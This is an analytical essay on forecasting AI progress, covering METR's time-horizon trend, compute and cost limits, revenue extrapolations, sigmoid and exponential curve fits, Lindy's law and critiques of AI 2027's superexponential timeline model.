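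Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale, as it does for AI benchmarks. A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80%, or odds of four to one. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds that many points, so it multiplies the odds of beating the previous program by four. Gains measured in degrees of temperature don't convert to odds as easily.

Research effort can be the growing input as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

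growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It held for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, and a growing workforce offset the decline. They also found declines of around 5% a year in research on crop yields, cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

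The chip figures illustrate how gradual such a slowdown can be. Each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stopped growing and the next doubling had still taken two years, the next ten doublings would have taken about 39 years instead of 20.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects to the word "harder". Chips were already about 32 million times denser than in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that doubling their density again took more people than the first doubling did. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but it is also an argument against treating exponential growth as the normal case.

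### How long the inputs can keep growing

Tadepalli estimates that training compute for leading models grows 4.5-fold a year. Only a small part of that growth comes from cheaper chips, since the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Most of it comes from higher spending on compute, which grows about 3.7-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply spending almost 700 times, so a company that now spends $1 billion a year would have to spend nearly $700 billion.

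Money may not be the first limit. In Forethought's essay, Ord also lists electricity, chip manufacturing and training data as limits. When computation grows faster than chip efficiency, electricity use has to grow to make up the difference. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, expect longer lead times to slow the growth of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how slower compute growth would affect METR's trend. They used OpenAI's own spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projection implies that compute will grow at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In their model, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than under a plain extrapolation. The delay is longer for higher thresholds because more of the wait falls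 after the slowdown begins.

Faster growth now makes a later slowdown less important. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months. If the doubling time is four months, a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. It would reach a working year in September 2028, when the slowdown would have had little time to take effect. Their four-year delay therefore applies to a forecast that recent measurements have already exceeded, though an earlier or deeper slowdown would still matter.

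In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a forum discussion of his essays held in February, Ord predicted that AI progress would slow appreciably from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. He thinks that adding compute to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is already becoming less effective, partly because high-quality text is running out. The compute used for reinforcement learning had room to grow roughly tenfold before it matched that of the first stage, and perhaps another tenfold after that. He expects scaling to be about half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020. He allows that a new way of using compute could take over, as has happened before.

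### The cost of running the models

Inference compute is the compute a reasoning model uses to produce each answer, and developers pay for it every time somebody uses the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare it with the compute used for reinforcement learning. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute usually takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

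Reinforcement learning could grow 10,000-fold at first because it started from a very small base. Once it takes up a large part of the training budget, it cannot grow that much again. Further gains from this kind of training would then have to come mostly from longer answers. Making answers 100 times longer would raise the cost of a one-dollar answer to a hundred dollars for every customer.

Ord makes a related argument about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He suspects that the cost of the longest tasks they can do is growing faster than the length of those tasks. For example, an agent might do a 16-hour task for $100, while a person paid $100 an hour would cost $1,600. If the agent's cost triples each time the length of task it can do doubles, then after seven doublings it can do a year's work for about $219,000, compared with $205,000 for the person. METR's chart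 would still show seven doublings, but few employers would have a reason to replace the person with the agent.

The tripling is only an assumption. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, Ord says that METR's limited data gave him only weak evidence of a noisy trend. The price of a fixed level of performance is also falling, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score, according to Epoch AI data quoted by Tadepalli. Part of that fall comes from pricing changes and from extra training that makes models cheaper to run. For openly available models on a test of graduate-level science, better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and cheaper hardware brings the total to about 4.2.

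At that rate, the cost of a year of the agent's work would fall from $219,000 to about $52,000 after one year. High running costs would then mostly delay the use of a new ability by a year or two, rather than prevent it. But long agent tasks may not get cheaper as quickly as answers to science questions, and nobody has yet published a comparably good record of their costs.

### Extrapolating revenue

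Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published a detailed case for long timelines in 2025, shortly after AI 2027 appeared. His median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

He extends the trend in the revenue of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to most of the industry and reports its sales every quarter. He prefers this because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and the trend in labour's share of the US economy would imply a wait of a century or more. His threshold is the yearly pay of remote jobs worldwide. He puts this at about $20 trillion by scaling up a US estimate of about $7.4 trillion and allowing for fewer such jobs in other countries. Companies spent roughly $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, so spending would have to double 7.6 times to reach the threshold.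 At Nvidia's exponential rate of growth, that would take seven or eight years.

Erdil doesn't trust this result. Between early 2023 and the time he wrote, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter. If that linear growth continued, revenue would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. He thinks that is far too pessimistic, but still expects growth to slow as revenue gets larger. Internet companies' revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. He therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years.

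In his other figures, revenue closely follows the supply of chips. The industry earned about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and that amount had barely changed since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become much better. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million human brains. This supports his view that AI needs far more hardware before it can replace most remote workers, although estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough. The figures also point to a weakness in his choice of trend, because Nvidia's sales measure what companies put into AI rather than what they get out of it.

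AI revenue is better evidence, and it grew very fast in early 2026. In a comment on Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), JoshYou estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 800% in 2025 and then tripled in a single quarter. By early May, reports put it close to $45 billion a year. JoshYou quotes an investor's data showing that the growth rates of fast-growing software companies typically fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Erdil assumes about the same. Anthropic's growth rate rose instead, though JoshYou expected it to fall within a few months.

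Schubert argues that such trends have shifted the burden of proof to anyone who expects very long timelines, who must now explain why revenue growth will slow dramatically. In 2020 a leading forecast of transformative AI relied on comparing computers with the human brain, so a cautious person could dismiss short timelines as speculation. Now METR measures what AI systems can do, and customers pay to use them. He thinks hype is a more convincing explanation for share prices than for people using AI every day and continuing to pay for it.

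Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, replies that a trend without a causal explanation can't support a forecast, and recalls *The Economist*'s joke extrapolation of when the first 14-bladed razor would arrive. AI tools could earn a great deal without replacing most workers. Ord raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's claim that compute and revenue have tripled together each year because better models bring in more customers. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, he suggests that revenue may instead determine how much compute the company can afford. High revenue would then keep the inputs growing for longer, but it wouldn't be evidence that more compute produces more revenue.

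By a rough calculation, the timeline depends heavily on whether growth slows. Anthropic's revenue alone would need 8.8 doublings to rise from $45 billion to Erdil's $20 trillion. At tenfold growth a year, well below its pace in early 2026, that would take less than three years. If growth started at that rate but slowed by 30% with each doubling, it would take about 15 years. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 is evidence against Erdil's slowdown rule, but it comes from one company over a short period. Someone who still accepts the rule can expect a fairly long timeline even after a year of tenfold growth.

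### Dividing the trend between compute and algorithms

Slower growth in compute matters less if much of the progress comes from elsewhere. Algorithmic progress, like an increase in compute, makes systems more capable, but it does so with the same computing power. To estimate its size, Whitfill and colleagues calculated how fast compute would have had to grow to explain METR's trend on its own, given how strongly the horizon responds to compute. Actual compute grew more slowly, and they attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. That difference is equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

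Tadepalli turns this into a share. Growth rates multiply, so he adds their logarithms:

ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5) ≈ 0.46

On this estimate, algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in time horizons (confidence interval 31% to 71%) and compute for the rest. Two other methods he mentions put algorithms' share at 40% and 52%.

In the earlier example, the horizon takes 28 months to grow from 16 hours to a working year. If compute's contribution to that growth halves and algorithmic progress continues unchanged, the horizon grows at 73% of its old pace (46% from algorithmic progress plus 27% from compute), and the same growth takes about 38 months. If compute stops growing, the pace falls to 46% and the growth takes 61 months. The next table repeats the calculation for the ends of the range.

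| Share of growth from algorithms | Months if compute growth halves | Months if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 43 | 90 |
| 46% | 38 | 61 |
| 71% | 33 | 39 |

Even a complete stop adds less than three years on the central estimate, a modest delay to people who expect AI to take decades. But the shares come from the slower trend up to 2025. Applying them to a four-month doubling time assumes that compute and algorithms contributed to the recent speed-up in the same proportions as before. If longer answers and more reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up, as Ord's work suggests, compute's share would now be larger.

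### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

The table is also based on the assumption that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate with less new compute. But they test ideas by training models, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in experiments. Whitfill and colleagues model this by assuming that ideas get harder to find and that compute for experiments limits the search. In their model, algorithmic progress and the time horizon both grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute doubles the wait from 28 months to 56. If compute stopped growing, progress would fade and the threshold would be practically out of reach.

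Adding human researchers to the model changes the first result only slightly. If staff still grows 1.6-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, making the wait about 51 months.

In their experiment with Llama and Qwen, the horizon rose fairly regularly with compute when algorithms stayed the same. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each group of results, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the experiment doesn't test this part of the model, because it can't show where new algorithms come from. The historical record doesn't settle the question either, because compute and algorithms improved together throughout.

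*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained small language models with and without various improvements to look for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half of the compute. One set of improvements would have produced a 21.7-fold gain if their separate effects multiplied, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Even with estimates from other research added, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

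Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The biggest change was replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The second change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. This fits poorly with Hanson's picture of many small improvements.

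If they are right, some of the recorded algorithmic progress was a delayed effect of growing compute. The transformer became more valuable each year because developers ran it on larger machines, even when nobody improved it. That part of the gain would stop growing when compute did, so the 61-month figure is probably too low. But the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model, so they had to extrapolate over a huge range. Their data also predate reasoning models, whose training may depend on scale differently.

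Companies that can't get more compute might also use more people, or AI systems that do research, to look for ideas that take little compute to test. Whether that would work depends on how easily researchers can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that estimated this elasticity in two ways. When they counted all the compute that companies use for research, the result was 2.58, so researchers could make up for much of the missing compute. If compute growth halved, the total wait might then stay close to 38 months, a delay of about 10 months. When they counted only experiments as large as the leading models, the result was indistinguishable from zero, which suggests a total wait of 51 months or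 more.

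## Whether the trend is about to level off

Slower growth in compute would slow the trend without necessarily ending it. Some critics go further and argue that the time horizon follows a sigmoid, a curve that looks exponential early on but later levels off. If its ceiling is below the forecaster's threshold, the time horizon will never reach that threshold. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found that the time horizon had already passed the curve's steepest point. New models soon exceeded the curve's ceiling, but that doesn't rule out a higher one.

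### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The logistic sigmoid has the formula

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The curve describes growth that slows as the remaining room shrinks:

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

While y is a tiny fraction of L, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, so growth is exponential. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that early data contain plenty of information about k but very little about the bracketed term, which sets the ceiling.

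Dividing the logistic formula by the exponential it initially follows gives 1 − y/L, so the curve's percentage shortfall from that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The curve is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half.

The table uses the earlier example, in which a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months and the threshold is a working year of 2,048 hours. The two sigmoids start with almost the same doubling time. All values are in hours.

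| Months from now | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 20,000 | Sigmoid, ceiling 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 128 | 127 | 121 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 975 | 681 |
| 28 | 2,048 | 1,859 | 1,016 |
| 36 | 8,192 | 5,815 | 1,610 |

The exponential reaches the threshold after 28 months, and the sigmoid with the high ceiling reaches it less than three weeks later. The sigmoid with the low ceiling never reaches it, but after a year it is only about 5% below the exponential, a gap far smaller than METR's margin of error for a single system. It falls to half the exponential's value only at about 28 months, when the exponential reaches the threshold.

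This assumes that the true curve is logistic, and it may not be. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a curve that grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and then slows. Even perfect data from before that point would fit any higher ceiling equally well. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would still give a definite ceiling, but its precision would come from the choice of formula.

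Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present. They also tend to put the ceiling near twice the current level, because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow abruptly.

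Data from further along an S-curve make its ceiling much easier to estimate. Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. If the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to within 10%, the uncertainty in the ceiling was below 20%, with 90% confidence. METR's horizon estimates are much less accurate than that. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty. An analyst who waits until the curve is halfway up will also have less than one doubling left to forecast.

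### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the most capable of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025. On their reading, progress since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 falls in the nearly straight middle of the S-curve, where the horizon grows by about the same number of minutes each month.

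The mean squared error (the average squared gap between a curve and the measured horizons) was 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The units are evidently minutes squared, so the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

This result depends heavily on how one counts errors. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for a model with a 160-minute horizon and ten times too high for GPT-2, which has a two-second horizon. The table shows how much each error adds to the total.

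| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too high at 160 minutes | 256 | 0.009 |
| Ten times too high at 2 seconds | 0.09 | 5.3 |

Squaring the errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. METR instead fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a given factor counts the same for an old model as for a new one. The exponential's squared errors over 15 models add up to about 5,100, and missing just two recent models by 50 minutes each would account for almost all of that. So the comparison mostly shows that METR's line fits the last few models poorly when errors are measured in minutes, and METR did not design the line to minimize those errors.

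Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they fitted each curve to a different target. They also measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting, which favours the sigmoid because it has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. A sigmoid with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best sigmoid can't fit noticeably worse than the best exponential if both are fitted to the same target.

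Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves was a better test, because it judged them by how well they predicted newer models. But none of the eight could level off, and Epoch constrained the quadratic to bend only upwards. Epoch didn't include a sigmoid, which would probably have done badly because growth had been speeding up.

The two sides disagree less than their competing curves suggest. According to Ge and colleagues, METR had fitted a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future, and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. In the current version of METR's appendix, Kwa and colleagues make a weaker claim, that without evidence of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Ge and colleagues offer a competing hypothesis but call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make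 a rigorous one of their own. *Position*, the version of their paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, has the blunter subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the disclaimer and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Multiplying two sigmoids

A fitted curve gives no reason for a plateau, so Ge and colleagues also built a model that does. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason:

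horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms are each a sigmoid function of the model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Ge and colleagues multiply the two terms because reasoning needs a good base model and adds a lot to what that model can do.

The fitted model places the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and projects the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, scaling up data and model size produced exponential growth until the cost became prohibitive, and reasoning took over soon enough to keep the overall curve rising. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

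The product of sigmoids has a mean squared error of 203.69, compared with 2,874.67 when both components grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues take this as support for sigmoids within their framework. But the simple sigmoid has a much lower error than both, at 27.37. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons, so they weren't minimizing squared error in minutes here either.

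They also prove that if any number of such technologies follow equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, their product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last, and then levels off. Between the first and last inflection points, an observer still sees rapid growth even though some of the technologies have already stalled.

Growth in that middle period is not quite exponential because, as Ge and colleagues note, its rate falls as each component levels off. With three technologies, the growth rate falls by about a third of its original value each time. If the product doubles every four months while all three are growing, it doubles every six months after the first levels off and every twelve after the second. In METR's record, by contrast, doubling times have shortened since 2023. The fitted model can accommodate this because reasoning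 contributes nothing before late 2024 and then adds new growth. The case for a plateau therefore depends on whether another technology will arrive in time, which the theorem doesn't address.

Ge and colleagues argue that anyone who extends METR's line is predicting that breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models will keep coming. They grant that this is a reasonable extrapolation, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but see no guarantee that the next technology will start to grow just as the last one levels off. But a list of known technologies will nearly always suggest a plateau, because nobody can list the ones that haven't been invented. A similar list drawn up in 2023 might well have left out reasoning models.

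### Through the ceiling

The simple sigmoid's forecast soon proved too low. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here was June 2025. METR's estimates for models released on either side of that date were under two hours for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which puts the ceiling at roughly four hours. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, though the margin of error included much lower values.

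On METR's newer tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, the equivalent ceiling would be about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 that spring. METR's lowest recalculation for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is just under that ceiling. But reducing the Mythos Preview estimate by the same proportion would still leave it above the ceiling, at about seven hours.

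Ge and colleagues had also suggested that growth might be linear, but that did no better. From o1, at 39 minutes in December 2024, to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon grew by about 12 minutes a month. At that pace it would have reached about four hours by April 2026, or six on the new tasks. At METR's original seven-month doubling time, it would have grown from GPT-5's level of about three and a half hours on the new tasks to about eight. All three extrapolations were too low, and the exponential came closest.

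The two-part model is harder to judge because its main prediction is about the months after July 2026, and the plot that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce ends with Mythos Preview in May. Until July the model follows METR's exponential, so it was also too low that spring. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports for METR's updated plot is evidence against a sudden halt in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence against a gradual slowdown, because a few slow months at the end would barely change a doubling time fitted to several years of models.

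A plateau on the chart could also come from the test. When METR measured Mythos Preview, it had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not have reliably distinguished a horizon of 50 hours from one of 500. Nguyen and Fithian's work also suggests that if tasks become steeply harder for AI beyond some length, measured horizons could bunch up there while the underlying ability keeps rising.

The later measurements therefore rule out a ceiling of four to six hours, and also the claim that growth had passed its inflection point by June 2025. Progress could still come from a series of technologies that each level off. Epoch's finding that reasoning models drove the recent speed-up fits that idea fairly well, and the limits on reinforcement learning that Ord describes are a reason to think that reasoning will level off too. If it does, growth at the present pace may require another new technology.

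### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

Scott Alexander answered the sigmoid argument in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but denies that anyone can predict from this when the bend will come. He argues that people who invoke the slogan tend to assume it will come at about the time they are looking at the chart.

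One of his examples is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The rates kept falling steadily, while each new projection showed them about to level off. Another is solar power, where the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast that annual growth would level off, but it didn't. He ranks the analysis by Ge and colleagues first among his examples, citing a chart that adds the next model released after it.

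Sandberg and colleagues give more examples. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since said a peak was imminent, but production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

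The lists from Alexander and from Sandberg and colleagues leave out the predictions of a plateau that came true. We should also expect a long run of failed predictions even for a trend that is about to end, because someone who predicts a plateau every year will be wrong every year until the last. The mathematical explanation for the bias is more persuasive than the list of cases, because it shows why a fitted sigmoid puts the bend too close to the present whatever the subject.

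Alexander includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limit. This is the pattern that Ge and colleagues describe. The last generation topped out at around 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

He argues that a good engineer could have worked out that limit in advance, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay to go further. People who understand the process behind a curve can sometimes find a ceiling that they couldn't find from the curve alone. In an idealised epidemic, for example, infections stop spreading once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2.5, that share is 60%, whatever the early case counts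 look like. AI has no known limit of this kind. Test scores have to level off at 100%, but as Ge and colleagues point out, the time horizon has no built-in maximum.

### Lindy's law

For anyone who doesn't trust the detailed models of AI progress, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He illustrates it with two geysers. An eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence for a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago, but one that erupted ten minutes ago will probably erupt again soon.

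The formula behind this follows from one assumption, that people come across a trend at a random moment in its life. Let *A* be the trend's age. If it lasts exactly a further time *t*, the fraction of its life that has passed is A/(A + t), and if it lasts longer, the fraction is smaller. For a random moment, the chance that this fraction is below any given value equals that value. So

chance of lasting at least a further t = A / (A + t)

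When *t* equals *A*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the current age. The average remaining life is infinite under this formula.

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%, as he says. The earlier example needs the trend to last another 28 months, and the chance of that is 7/9.33, or 75%.

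That 75% combines the age of the longer trend with the speed of the more recent one. The horizon has been growing since 2019, but it has doubled about every four months only since the speed-up that Epoch dates to April 2024. Counting from that date, the faster trend is about 31 months old.

| Trend | Age | Time needed for seven doublings | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from 2019, recent pace | 7 years | 28 months | 75% |
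| Age and average pace from 2019 | 7 years | 45 months | 65% |
| Age and pace from April 2024 | 31 months | 28 months | 53% |

The last two rows are at least consistent. Someone who believes in the fast trend should give it only slightly better than even odds of lasting until the predicted date. The older, slower trend has better odds of lasting until its predicted date, but that date is nearly a year and a half later.

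A trend can also end by speeding up or slowing down without leveling off. Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend "changes shape", and the last change was an acceleration. The 47% chance that the fast trend ends within 28 months therefore includes futures in which growth speeds up again, and others in which it returns to its old pace and the forecast date comes about a year later.

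The choice of age is one of several problems with using the rule to make predictions. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* mentions others, such as what ratio of past to future life to assume and how often to revise the estimate. The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life is also doubtful. People study a trend because it has become impressive, so they rarely look at one that has just begun or that ended early.

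A trend's age may have no effect on how much longer it lasts. In *The Lindy Effect*, forum user skybrian gives the example of a radioactive particle, which has the same chance of decaying in the next hour however long it has already existed. If the trend in AI had a constant 10% chance of ending each year, it would have a 78% chance of lasting another 28 months. With a 20% chance of ending each year, that would fall to 59%. These figures would be the same whether the trend was two years old or seventy. We can't tell which yearly chance is right from a single trend that hasn't ended yet.

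The rule's result also depends on the quantity it is applied to. Alexander applies it to years. Applying it to doublings gives a horizon that has doubled 14.8 times, from GPT-2's two seconds to 16 hours, a 68% chance of doubling seven more times, to 2,048 hours. Applying it to the horizon in hours gives a median ceiling of 32 hours and less than a 1% chance of reaching 2,048. Sandberg and colleagues explain that this last version is a mistake because a sigmoid spends most of its time close to zero or close to its ceiling, so it is unlikely to be halfway up at a random moment. They accept the rule for estimating the date of the inflection point when the starting date is known, but urge caution even there.

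Alexander offers Lindy's law only for people who claim to know nothing about the process, and says that anyone predicting a plateau should either use it or produce a model. But forecasters do know something about the process, and he reports that those who study the inputs closely think companies can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. OpenAI's spending projection also shows compute growth slowing only from around 2028. Someone who believed that projection would put the chance of the trend ending within two years below Alexander's 22%, and would raise the chance for the years after 2028.

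## Faster-than-exponential curves and self-accelerating research

The shortest timelines usually assume that AI progress will be faster than exponential. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, finds two reasons for this in AI 2027's model. A critic can accept either one and reject the other. The first is that AI will speed up research into better AI. The second is that once an AI can handle long tasks, doubling their length again may get easier, even if research goes no faster.

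### AI 2027's model, step by step

Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon model simulates many possible futures, varying most of the uncertain quantities between them. In 2025, the blogger and computational physicist titotal worked through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. For much of the critique, titotal follows the forecasters' central values through the calculation.

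Every simulation starts in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and the program then picks a growth curve. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalls giving 45% of the weight to an exponential, 45% to a superexponential and 10% to growth slower than exponential, while titotal puts the first two at roughly 40% each. The horizon doubles every 4.5 months on the exponential curve. The superexponential starts with the same doubling time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third 3.65.

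Next, the program finds when the curve reaches the threshold for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is about 250 working hours, or 1,000 times the starting horizon, so the horizon has to double ten times. That takes 45 months on the exponential and 29 on the superexponential. The program adds a few months for developers to make the system cheap and fast enough.

The last step shortens the wait to account for AI's help with the research along the way. The program treats the 45 or 29 months as an amount of progress and calculates how quickly researchers would get through it. At the start, AI makes algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast. This multiplier rises as the simulation gets closer to a superhuman coder. The program averages it with a multiplier of 1 for computing power, which AI doesn't speed up. If the research multiplier reaches 5, overall progress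 is three times as fast.

If the multiplier climbs from 1.1 to 5 by a constant percentage for each month of progress, the 45 months shrink to about 28 and the 29 months to about 18. In the simulations that the forecasters call exponential, a doubling takes only about a month and a half by the end, so those simulations are superexponential too, as titotal points out.

### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

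The superexponential curve has an unusual mathematical property. Take a first doubling of 4 months and make each later one 10% shorter. The time needed for *n* doublings is

S = 4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … + 4 × 0.9^(n−1)

Multiplying everything by 0.9 gives almost the same list of terms, without the 4 at the beginning and with one extra term, 4 × 0.9^n, at the end. Subtracting the new list from the old one cancels everything in between:

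S − 0.9S = 4 − 4 × 0.9^n, so S = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As *n* grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 40 months but never passes it, however many doublings there are. The table uses the earlier starting horizon of 16 hours.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Months, exponential | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 working months | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 8 working years | 40 | 26.1 |
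| 20 | 8,192 working years | 80 | 35.1 |
| 40 | 8.6 billion working years | 160 | 39.4 |

The time until the curve reaches infinity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens. With a first doubling of 4 months, that is 80 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last and 20 months if each is 20% shorter. AI 2027 uses a first doubling of 4.5 months and 10% shortening, which gives 45 months. When titotal tried to calculate the horizon this curve predicts for 2030, the result was a complex number, because the formula has no meaningful value after the curve reaches infinity.

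titotal grants that a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. The practical problem is that the starting horizon and the threshold don't affect the date when the curve reaches infinity, and they matter less to the forecast as that date gets closer. Moving from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's ten years adds 28 months to the forecast on a plain exponential, but only about eight on AI 2027's superexponential.

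### A sloth with an abacus

Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, tested this weakness by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

Fifteen minutes is 60 billion times as long as 15 nanoseconds, or about 36 doublings. Those extra doublings would delay the forecast by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months on the superexponential, even before counting any research speed-up. The delay is shorter because each doubling takes extremely little time by the point the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

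The AI 2027 writers conceded that they had built the superexponential in a "quick-and-dirty" way that doesn't work for arbitrary starting points. But they said no one should apply it to the sloth, since there was neither an accelerating trend at horizons that short nor a theoretical reason to expect one. In a similar defence, Mowshowitz says he thinks the acceleration should begin once the horizon is at least minutes long, because an AI that can only do tasks lasting seconds saves a researcher little time.

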